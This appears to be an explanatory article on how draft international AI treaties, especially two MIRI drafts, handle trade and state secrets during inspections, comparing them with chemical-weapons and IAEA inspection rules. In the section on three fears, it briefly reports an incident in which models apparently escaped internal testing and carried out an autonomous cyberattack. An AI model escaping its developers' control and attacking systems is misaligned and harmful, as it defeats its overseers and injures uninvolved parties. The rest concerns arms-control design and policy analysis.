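# How draft AI treaties protect secrets during inspections

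## What an inspector could learn, and why it matters

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would need verification, a way for each member state to judge whether the others are complying. Satellites can find a large data centre, and intelligence agencies can estimate its electricity use, but neither can reliably determine which computations it runs. Several groups have therefore published draft treaties that would send inspectors into data centres and AI companies. An inspector with enough access to determine whether a company has broken the rules will usually be able to see much else, including commercially valuable and militarily useful information. Treaty drafters have to decide what inspectors may see, what they may take away and who receives their findings. The inspection systems for nuclear material and chemical weapons offer precedents.

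An AI data centre is an industrial building full of specialised chips, wired together so that thousands can work on a single computation. Developers use it to train and deploy models. In training, a program passes huge amounts of text, images or other data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. In deployment, the finished model answers requests from users. Most of the people who do this work are civilians. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that private firms and research organisations dominate AI development, unlike the development of some military technologies. Because a treaty binds governments, the inspected state (the state on whose territory or under whose control an inspection takes place) would be opening up secrets that mostly belong to others.

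### What a data centre and an AI company hold

The most valuable single item is the file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, so a data centre may hold many versions of a model, including ones the company has never released. A leak would harm the developer, and it could also harm other people if the model can help someone attack computer networks or build a weapon. Nobody can recall a copied file. The developer can make the stolen model less valuable by training a better one, but the stolen model will still work.

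Training code is different, because much of its value lies in ideas small enough to remember. The code records the model's architecture, the procedure that adjusts the weights and the settings that make the procedure work, which developers often find only after many expensive failures. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that people notice a great deal around them and recall it later, whereas programmers can write inspection software to store and transmit only the required result. A company cannot make an inspector forget a method and can only hope that it becomes obsolete. A leaked method could also damage the agreement. Many proposals limit the number of arithmetic steps (FLOP) in a training run, and a more efficient method lets whoever obtains it build a stronger model within the same limit.

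Training data may include material that the developer bought or created at great cost, as well as personal information about people who have never heard of the developer. Customer data, meaning the questions and documents that users submit and the answers they get back, can include medical details, information about unreleased products or a ministry's internal papers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes both kinds of data as highly sensitive industry information, along with weights and algorithms. A leak would often harm people or firms with no part in the inspection, and although a court might award them money, it could not make the information private again.

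Chip designs usually belong to another company, the hardware vendor. An inspector might need to examine them because some verification schemes rely on the chips to report their own use, and those reports are unreliable if someone has tampered with the chip. Baker and colleagues list checking a scan of a chip's physical layout against its design files as an unsolved problem. This check could expose the design unless the parties found a way to shield it. Commercial harm would come slowly, since a rival would still have to manufacture the chip and few plants can. A security flaw is more urgent because an attacker who found one could use it against every site with the same chip, and fixing it might require replacing the hardware.

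Some of the machines may also do military or intelligence work, so even their locations can be sensitive. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that a verifier would like to confirm that every chip is at its declared location, while a military that depends on those chips will not want a rival to know where they all are. A state can partly undo this harm by moving chips or changing its plans, at some expense, but the rival will still have learned about its strength.

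Inspectors also have secrets to protect. Harack notes that a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. A developer who sees the questions in advance can also train the model to pass them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats both the developer's weights and the evaluator's test prompts as secrets that need protection.

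### Three separate fears

People may worry about inspections for different reasons. One is the fear of losing commercial value to theft, and a current example of such theft involved no inspector. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US security agencies said that six China-based firms had used large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to extract capabilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

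That episode suggests that rivals would use an inspector's notes if they could get them. It also shows that some of the value already leaks through products on public sale. Harack and colleagues reason that an inspection does no further harm to secrecy where other channels have already revealed everything it could reveal. Distillation falls far short of that, because it works on models that outsiders can query and yields an imitation rather than the weights, the code or an unreleased model.

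The fear of exposing military capability is different, because the inspecting state gains what the inspected state loses. Baker and colleagues judge that arms-control negotiators have historically cared most about leaks that create serious security risks, and less about trade secrets. It is also hard to imagine a payment that would make up for a military loss, whereas compensation can cover at least part of a commercial one.

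The remaining fear is that a dangerous model or method spreads to others, such as criminals or a third government. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an autonomous cyberattack that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July 2026. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out. The incident was an escape from internal testing, not a theft of weights, but it gives an idea of what a thief might obtain. Both sides of an inspection have reason to prevent this spread, but the inspecting government needs more than good faith. It must be able to keep what it has learned away from everyone else, including disloyal staff and the targets of its own hackers.

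### The trade-off between transparency and security

The standard account of why states resist inspectors comes from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Arms races are expensive, and both sides would save money by agreeing on limits. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why they rarely do, because a state could always prove its compliance by letting the other side look wherever it liked. But the other side would then also see the state's weaknesses.

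Their model has two states. State B can secretly invest in arms, and state A watches for it. Let τ be the probability that A detects the investment in a given period. If B stays closed, A has only its own intelligence services and τ is low. If B admits inspectors, τ rises, but A's prospects in a war or an arms race may improve too, because the inspectors learn other things along the way. An agreement then has to meet two conditions:

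- τ must be at least some minimum, τ_min, or B will find it worthwhile to cheat.
- τ must be no more than some maximum, τ_max, or A will do better by exploiting what it has learned than by honouring the deal.

Where A's own intelligence is not good enough, a deal exists only if τ_min ≤ τ_max; otherwise, no level of openness will work. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, the upper limit would vanish, and in the model a deal would always be available, however strong B's temptation to cheat. This is a good theoretical argument for managed access, the rules that let inspectors settle a compliance question while the inspected side shields unrelated secrets. Shielding raises τ_max, but it helps only if it does not also hide violations, since hiding them would lower τ.

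Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections of the 1990s because it believed that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement of the period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the national-security magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) adds the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty that followed left out underground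 tests, the one category that needed intrusive verification.

The severity of the trade-off depends heavily on what else is near the thing being inspected. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which inspectors could check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which might take them into many military bases. A shared data centre looks hard to inspect without exposing other secrets, since a bank's records, a ministry's documents and a training run may occupy neighbouring racks. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a leak matters only if it shifts the balance between two states, so a company's losses matter only indirectly and the spread of an AI model to third parties is left out.

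Harack and colleagues accept the trade-off but are more hopeful. They argue that its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond whether a country is complying, and how much the other side could find out anyway. Engineers can change only the second factor. Harack and colleagues think workable compromises are likely for most of the AI agreements they study. They also expect that a mechanism good enough to reassure armies and intelligence agencies could usually protect commercial and personal information. That seems plausible for equipment that reveals only a result, but less so for human inspectors, because an escort who knows which rooms are militarily sensitive may not recognise a valuable training trick on a whiteboard.

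### Why technology woven into civilian industry is harder to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two properties to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it is low, inspectors must look harder. The second, integration, is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. When it is high, each inspection reveals more about matters outside the agreement.

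Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies on both measures. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but the technology performs few tasks and is usually kept separate from everything else. States could therefore tolerate intrusive inspections. In 1967, West German officials did fear that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage, but they raised no security worry beyond the civil nuclear programme. The worst combination, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", is a technology that is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They put cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology in this group. A biological weapons treaty exists, but it has no inspection system, partly because effective checks could have exposed the trade secrets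 of civilian biotechnology firms.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. Their prediction is an extrapolation, since their data set excludes components such as microprocessors. Their reasoning about AI also concerns access to algorithms, whereas an agreement that counted chips and monitored training runs would start with things that are much easier to observe.

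Daley imagines a US-Chinese agreement under which each side declares any training run above a computation threshold and lets the other monitor it. He places the necessary hardware somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A large cluster of chips is a physical installation that depends on power, cooling and a concentrated supply chain, which makes it easier to monitor. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, wiring, utilisation, network traffic and details of the training job. From these it could work out how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

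Daley adds that records that look harmless today may reveal more when a rival analyses them with next year's AI, especially in combination with satellite images, hiring patterns and publications. Older treaties faced a milder form of this problem. The inspected state will therefore assume the worst and offer less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access. Daley proposes that the inspected party should be able to check what monitors collected, kept and disclosed, and that the system should separate the compliance result from everything else. He concedes that it is still conjecture whether this can work against a determined state.

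### The two comparison regimes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows states without nuclear weapons to produce nuclear fuel if the agency can verify that the use is peaceful. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, stress that the agency cannot punish anyone, though its board can refer a state to the UN Security Council. Routine inspections mainly test whether a state's declarations about its nuclear material are true. The Additional Protocol covers material and activities that a state has not declared. The board approved its model text in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. The protocol requires fuller reporting and lets the agency visit locations beyond those it routinely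 inspects, a right called complementary access. Harack and colleagues explain that checking for undeclared material and activities is harder because a state can simply show what it has, but needs far more evidence to show that it has nothing else.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they own. Its inspecting body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which had 193 member states in 2024, verifies the destruction of declared weapons and weapons plants, checks that civilian chemical sites are not making weapons, and investigates alleged violations. A member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another state, whether or not the site has been declared. Chemical weapons have a narrow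 military role, but much of civilian industry uses the chemistry behind them, and Vaynman and Volpe record that chemical firms pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. The CWC is therefore a closer precedent for AI than the nuclear regime on commercial confidentiality.

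## The published drafts and their secrecy clauses

As of December 2026, no international agreement in force gives foreign inspectors the right to enter an AI data centre or an AI company. No government has signed any of the draft treaties that would create such a right.

The two most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers expect artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at all mental tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. They want governments to prevent its development, possibly for decades, until somebody knows how to make it safe. MIRI published its first draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It in September 2025, alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The drafters call it an illustration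 and admit that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a revised version for MIRI's technical governance team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026, and still wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

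An older and much shorter draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), proposed a worldwide limit on the computation that developers may use to build an AI system. Governments have negotiated one comparable text themselves, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which involves no inspectors. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.

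| Text | Inspecting body | Type of inspection | Secrecy clause | Managed-access procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 MIRI draft | International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) | Continuous monitoring of declared chip clusters; challenge inspections | Yes, in several articles | None in the article on challenge inspections |
| November 2025 MIRI draft | Member states, chiefly the US and China, coordinated by the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) | Continuous monitoring; on-site approval of larger training runs; challenge inspections | Yes, but the US and China receive everything the CTB holds | None, though sensitive sites may get less physical access |
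| Miotti's compute-cap treaty | "Independent evaluators" and an agency, both still to be negotiated | Left to a later protocol | None | None |
| Council of Europe convention | None | None; states report on themselves | None for inspections | None |

### What the MIRI drafts restrict

Both MIRI drafts ban any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP. They also ban runs of more than 10^23 FLOP that further train an existing model, since many strong models are already public and nobody can recall them. Before starting a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state must report it to the inspecting body, which may monitor it. Smaller runs need no permission. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the limit. Every threshold is a best guess that the drafters expect negotiators to revise.

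A second limit applies to hardware. The drafts measure computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. Any connected group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) is a "covered chip cluster". Its owner must keep it in a declared facility and accept continuous monitoring, whatever the chips are used for.

The number 16 comes from a calculation of how long a small hidden cluster would need to break the rules. The time for a training run is

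t = C / (n × r × u),

where C is the total FLOP, n the number of chips, r the peak speed of each chip and u the fraction of that speed the run achieves. With 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them at 50 per cent utilisation therefore manage about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, a run reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. Somebody with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could enter the monitored range within about a week, but would need great patience to reach the banned one.

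The FLOP thresholds determine which developers must show their code and data. The cluster limit, which triggers monitoring, applies much more widely because three standard servers with eight H100s each are enough to cross it if they are in the same building. A hospital that had never trained a model could be covered. MIRI's drafters expect some small clusters to move into larger data centres, with their owners using them remotely. That would simplify inspection but put many owners' secrets in the same place. Both drafts discourage states from housing AI chips with unrelated computers. Separation would reduce this problem, but the drafters recommend it because mixed sites make chip use harder to verify, and they concede that it may not be worth the inconvenience.

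States would also have to give the inspecting body a register of their clusters within 120 days of the agreement's start and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. As Harack and colleagues pointed out, a military that relies on such chips will not want a rival to have that list. MIRI's commentary cites a good precedent in the 1991 START I treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons through a separate classified agreement. Article V of the MIRI drafts, which creates the chip register, contains no such arrangement.

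### Who would do the inspecting

The September draft creates the ISIA, a new international agency with the same three-part structure as the OPCW. All member states sit in a Conference of the Parties, which sets policy and the budget. An Executive Council of 15 states, five of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council, oversees compliance. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General does the daily work. The agency's own staff carry out monitoring and inspections. If they do not respond within 30 days to a report of a planned training run, the run may normally go ahead.

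In the November draft, the Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China. Both must agree to every decision, including whether to order a challenge inspection. Under the September draft, a majority of the Council can order one. The CTB sets standards and collects information, but the member states do much of the checking with their own people. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at a facility and approve in writing any training run above 10^22 FLOP. The two countries also interview researchers and may place auditors inside organisations that seem likely to do forbidden research.

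The change makes the treaty much less dependent on trust in a new institution, since the United States and China would rely on their own inspectors. The commentary to the September draft had already raised the possibility of starting with those two countries alone, because governments might not trust a new agency to resist its strongest members. But the change raises a confidentiality problem, because a British or French developer would have to show its training code to representatives of two foreign governments, each with companies of its own to protect. Developers could still worry under the ISIA, whose staff would also come from member states, but those staff would not be working for their home governments.

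The two drafts have nearly identical monitoring methods, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and devices on the chips themselves. Operators may have to declare what their chips are doing, and the inspecting body may rerun a declared job to check the declared result. The drafts differ on where reruns happen, which matters for secrecy. Under the September draft, the ISIA reruns jobs at its own facility, so code and data would have to leave the operator's building. The November draft does not specify a place, so a rerun could happen on site.

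### Secrecy clauses in the MIRI drafts

Both texts address confidentiality briefly in several articles. The article on training gives inspectors supervised access to data, with logs of who looked at what and protection against copying. Another article requires officials who report on researchers to keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. During a challenge inspection, inspectors must take "absolute care" of the inspected state's sensitive information and pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement. When the inspecting body tests a model, other states cannot access it unless its owner agrees, but the Director-General may release detailed information if that seems necessary to reduce the risk of extinction.

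A general clause also requires the division that gathers information from governments and informants to take precautions to protect "commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets". MIRI's commentary quotes a similar rule from the IAEA's standard inspection agreement, under which the agency must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The MIRI version covers more kinds of secret but omits "every", which makes the duty weaker on paper.

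All these clauses specify a result but not how to achieve it. Suppose inspectors at a suspected site ask to enter a room where engineers have written a new training technique on a whiteboard. Neither draft states whether the host may wipe the board, or what the inspectors can demand instead if the host refuses them entry. The duty of absolute care begins once the inspectors know the secret, and the inspectors judge what is pertinent. That may be adequate for a document, which an inspector can leave behind, but it does little to protect a method that the inspector remembers.

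Article VII comes closest to managed access. In the September draft it is a single sentence under which the ISIA will treat clusters differently according to their national-security sensitivity and how likely they are to be used for AI. The November draft adds that sensitive facilities "might have" more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for inspectors who enter. According to the commentary, the provision is meant for military and intelligence data centres, some of which may exceed the cluster limit while doing nothing related to AI. The idea is sensible, but the article doesn't specify who decides that a site is sensitive or what the owner must offer in return for keeping people out. A government could therefore apply the label to a building where it was hiding a training run. Scher and colleagues raise a different concern, that other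 states may see unequal treatment as unfair.

The November draft also contains one protection for interviews with researchers. The researcher's home state may oversee them "to ensure no misconduct". An official in the room could presumably object to a question that strayed into trade secrets, but would also make it harder for the researcher to admit that a forbidden project existed. MIRI's separate whistleblower protections partly offset this, because researchers can report violations anonymously.

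A footnote in both sets of commentary states that verifiers should have access only to the information they need, and that their methods should be secure and, when possible, narrow in scope. This principle is clearer than anything in the articles, but it would not be binding because it appears in commentary. The footnote also names the IAEA as the verifier, apparently by mistake.

MIRI leaves many details of both drafts to annexes that it has not written. Notes in square brackets mark the gaps, such as the exact definition of an AI chip, how to monitor permitted training runs and how to destroy old hardware. MIRI points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also leaves inspection details to agreements between the IAEA and each country, which is a fair defence of a first draft. But none of the notes in the articles on training, chips and inspections lists managed access as a detail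 to be settled later, which suggests that MIRI overlooked it or thought the general duties sufficient. The CTB could still fill the gap, because the November draft lets it set inspection protocols, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

The drafts differ most in who receives the information. The September draft has the ISIA keep what it learns about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation, while the November draft requires the CTB to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Much of the secrecy wording is the same in both, but in the November draft it offers little protection against those two governments.

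Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their plan, along with the loss of the American lead in AI, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse. In the second stage of the gradual route they sketch to the agreement, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. These reports would cover purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centres, but not model weights or algorithms. The full agreement drops that exclusion and requires developers to report all training code for monitored runs and hand over checkpoints on request.

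Governments' willingness to accept such exposure depends on how much they fear AI. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that states accepted IAEA inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war would be intolerable, and expects states with a similar fear of AI to care less about sovereignty. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which an inspecting state honours a deal as long as the deal is worth more to it than exploiting what it has learned. If both sides thought winning an AI race would be fatal, they would have much less use for stolen training methods. The argument is weaker for a government that fears superintelligence only mildly and wants the commercial benefits of any AI short of it.

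### Miotti's treaty and other proposals

Miotti sets the main ban at 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI later did, and requires states to regulate systems above 10^21. The two bans differ slightly because Miotti counts 32-bit operations, whereas MIRI uses the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher. Miotti's treaty applies to both military and civilian systems. States must report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips, and the reporting procedure must make it possible to verify declared sites and detect secret ones.

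It does not establish a body to do this work. Under Article V, states recognise that they need a protocol for investigations by "independent evaluators" on their territory and undertake to negotiate one in good faith. Article VI contains a similar undertaking about an international agency. The draft has no secrecy clause. The closest wording is in the preamble, where states express support for efforts to find privacy-preserving ways to monitor hardware, but the preamble does not oblige them to use these methods.

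This omission matters more because some intrusive duties would apply from the start, without waiting for the later negotiations. Civilian developers would have to report evidence of dangerous AI development and "insights about dangerous capabilities" through a new communication channel, and the draft sets no limit on who could read the reports or what readers could do with them. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it, quite possibly before states had agreed on a confidentiality rule.

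Miotti took some principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the CWC, and others from the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a 2023 blueprint. Finke mentions another proposal to limit frontier AI, the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues wrote in 2025 for the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with threats to human survival.

Finke's own paper is about how an agreement should end, and it contains no treaty text. It starts from a computation limit like MIRI's and refers readers to other work on verification, so it recommends no rules on inspections or secrecy. Finke proposes a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it. If members cannot agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two more years or end it. A state could withdraw at four months' notice if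 extraordinary events required it.

A state that withdraws from the treaty keeps whatever its inspectors have learned, so a duty of confidentiality would have to continue after membership ended. The November draft requires twelve months' notice and obliges the departing state to give up or disable its chip clusters, but its withdrawal article contains no rule about secrets.

The most recent proposal is *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), an article on the legal website Just Security. Martin and Kelly argue that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Auditors would need some of the same protections as inspectors, because a company's internal records can reveal as much as a visit to its server halls.

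### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe adopted its convention in May 2024, two months after the draft text went to its ministers' representatives. Unlike the researchers' proposals, it creates legal duties for states that ratify it. Its purpose is to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States must, for example, have measures to identify and document the risks of AI systems and, where appropriate, to require tests before a system's first use. Each state can choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

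Monitoring relies on the states themselves. They meet in a Conference of the Parties, report on what they have done and maintain mechanisms to oversee compliance. No foreign official has a right to enter a company or examine a model, so the convention needs no rules on what inspectors may see.

A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that those activities comply with international law and respect its democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run at a company's data centre will usually count as such research, and training runs are the main thing Miotti and MIRI want inspectors to check.

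The negotiators thus avoided the conflict between openness and secrecy by excluding most of the activities that would cause it. Their decision is limited evidence of what governments would accept in an arms-control treaty, because the convention deals with rights and was not meant to prevent an arms race. Many of the same states admit inspectors to their chemical plants and nuclear sites. But those inspections depend on detailed rules about what the host may shield, and nobody has yet written equivalent rules into an AI treaty.

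## Who can order an inspection and who can stop it

The rules on who can order an inspection and who can stop one are the inspected state's first protection for its secrets, since an inspection that doesn't happen can't reveal any. But a cheating state can use the same rules to avoid being caught. The CWC lets a single member state trigger an inspection. Under the Additional Protocol the IAEA decides, and both MIRI drafts require the approval of a political council.

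### A state's request under the CWC

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages member states to settle doubts by asking each other. A state has ten days to answer, but the state that asked can request a challenge inspection without waiting for the answer, provided that the inspection's sole purpose is to resolve a question about compliance.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to its Executive Council of 41 member states. The Convention's annex on *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires the request to identify the state to be inspected and the type of site, describe the suspected violation, cite the relevant provisions and include the information behind the suspicion. States must not make unfounded requests. The Director-General checks that the request is complete but does not judge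 whether the suspicion is justified. He or she then prepares to send a team.

The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The Council has 41 members, so a block needs 31 votes. If both states in the dispute sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote, and nine abstentions are enough for the inspection to go ahead. Arms-control specialists call this a "red light" procedure, because the inspection proceeds unless the Council stops it.

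Any penalty for abuse comes after the inspection, when the Council reviews the inspectors' final report. The Council must consider whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, whether that state should pay any of the cost. This only weakly deters espionage, because an inspection costs little compared with the value of a good industrial secret. The Director-General also passes the request to the accused state, which is a stronger deterrent. A state that explains its suspicion in detail may reveal which satellite or informant it relied on, and this discourages honest requests as well as abusive ones.

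The draft treaties give the accused state no veto over inspections, but national law can create one. For example, a 1998 US statute lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

### The IAEA's own decision under the Additional Protocol

The IAEA can carry out complementary access without a vote or an accusation from another state. It gained this freedom because of its experience in Iraq. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* says the agency's annual visits to declared facilities there had missed almost all of the secret weapons programme.

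The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) gives two purposes for complementary access: to check that a state has no undeclared nuclear material, and to resolve questions or inconsistencies in what the state has reported. The protocol's model text adds a third purpose, to confirm that a facility the state has declared closed really is closed.

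The agency needs more justification to visit some places than others. It can pick locations on a nuclear site or at a uranium mine without suspecting anything. To visit a factory that makes centrifuge parts, or a location the state has never declared, it needs a question or an inconsistency to resolve. It must normally let the state explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

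The IAEA finds such inconsistencies by comparing what a state reports with what IAEA inspectors find and with outside information, according to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026). One of the agency's databases collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then check the entries by hand. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's consent. It would give a future inspecting body grounds for suspicion that didn't depend on governments sharing information from secret sources.

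The protocol also forbids the agency to verify states' declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors cannot routinely work through a state's whole list of declared locations, and the written notice for each visit must give the reasons for it and the activities planned. This limits the burden on industry, but only loosely, because the protocol sets no number and the agency itself decides how many selective visits are too many. Still, a company is unlikely to see inspectors every month merely because it appears on a list.

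### Approval by a council in the MIRI drafts

Scher and colleagues name the CWC as the model for their challenge inspections, and the September draft has nearly the same article. But under the CWC, an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it, whereas both drafts require an Executive Council to approve it first. If the council cannot agree, the inspection does not happen.

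Starting the process requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". A member state can make a request, or the Council can act on an analysis by the inspecting body's information division. The Council may then ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. Neither draft defines "credible", lists what a request must contain or forbids unfounded requests. Neither excludes the accuser and the accused from the vote or provides for a later review of whether a request was abusive.

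The approval vote partly makes up for this. A company would rather have the Council reject a weak request than learn months later that the inspection should not have happened. But the vote protects the company only if the Council's members look at the evidence, and without a duty to give reasons, they could vote according to their alliances instead.

Both drafts also cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one state's territory. The CWC and the Additional Protocol have no such cap. Caps are more common in agreements between two rivals, such as New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The MIRI cap protects countries better than companies, because nothing prevents all 20 inspections from falling on the same developer. It also makes no exception for emergencies, so a state that had received its twentieth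 inspection in October would face no more challenge inspections that year unless the Council raised the limit.

The drafts differ most on the voting rule. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the September text, requires eight of the Council's 15 votes to order an inspection and gives the five permanent members of the UN Security Council no veto. The same majority can raise the annual cap. The November text requires consensus for both decisions, so the United States and China each have a veto, as will any country that later joins the Council.

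### A Chinese request to inspect an American site

Suppose China learns from satellite images and a whistleblower that an American company is operating a large undeclared chip cluster in Texas. Under the CWC's rules, China could request an inspection, and it would go ahead unless three-quarters of the Council objected within 12 hours. Under the September draft, China would need seven other votes in favor of the inspection. The United States could vote against the request and lobby its allies, but could not defeat it alone.

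Under the November draft, the United States could block the inspection by voting no, without giving a reason or offering other evidence that the site was innocent. China could raise a formal concern under the article on disputes, and the United States would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If China found the answer unconvincing, it could ask the Council to find a violation, but that decision would also require American agreement.

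China would still have other sources of information, including the CTB's records from declared American data centres, and the United States must not interfere with Chinese satellites or other national technical means. But those records reveal little about a building the United States has not declared.

Under the November draft, a state with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers and bombing data centres. These must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in urgent cases, the state must try milder measures first. The draft gives sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council as examples, but does not mention inspections. The state needs no prior approval, so if these conditions were met, China could attack the building in Texas without American consent,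 though it would need that consent to send an inspector there. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and China could veto any finding against itself.

The same rules would protect a Chinese site from an American request, but would not protect sites in any other country. If the United States and China agreed to inspect a laboratory in France, the French government would have no vote. The two countries with the most advanced AI industries could keep challenge inspectors out indefinitely, while every other member would have to admit them within a day.

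The veto protects secrets better than any other provision in these texts, and the two governments might refuse to join without it. But it severely weakens verification. Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections "a critical function" because states that see no credible threat of detection may fear that their rivals will cheat. Reciprocity could reduce the problem, since a government that refused every request could expect its own requests to be refused. Each side might also treat a refusal as evidence of guilt. But a state that was hiding a training run would probably still refuse, because a little suspicion would harm it less than proof.

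Earlier agreements between rivals avoided this difficulty by deciding in advance where inspectors could go. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections at listed sites, with no vote on each one. A similar quota in the November draft, even of two or three sites a year, would limit what either country exposed without letting the accused country decide whether an inspection went ahead.

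### Refusing individual inspectors

A state may accept an inspection but object to a particular inspector. It may suspect that the inspector works for an intelligence service, or know that they used to work for a competitor. All three regimes allow such objections, but they differ on when a state must make them.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, the OPCW sends every member a list of proposed inspectors. A state has 30 days to reject any of them and need not give a reason. It can also object later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the state has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. If a state rejects so many inspectors that the OPCW cannot do its work, the Director-General refers the matter to the Executive Council. No national of the requesting or inspected state may serve on a challenge inspection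 team. The requesting state may propose an observer. The inspected state can refuse to admit the observer, but the final report will record the refusal.

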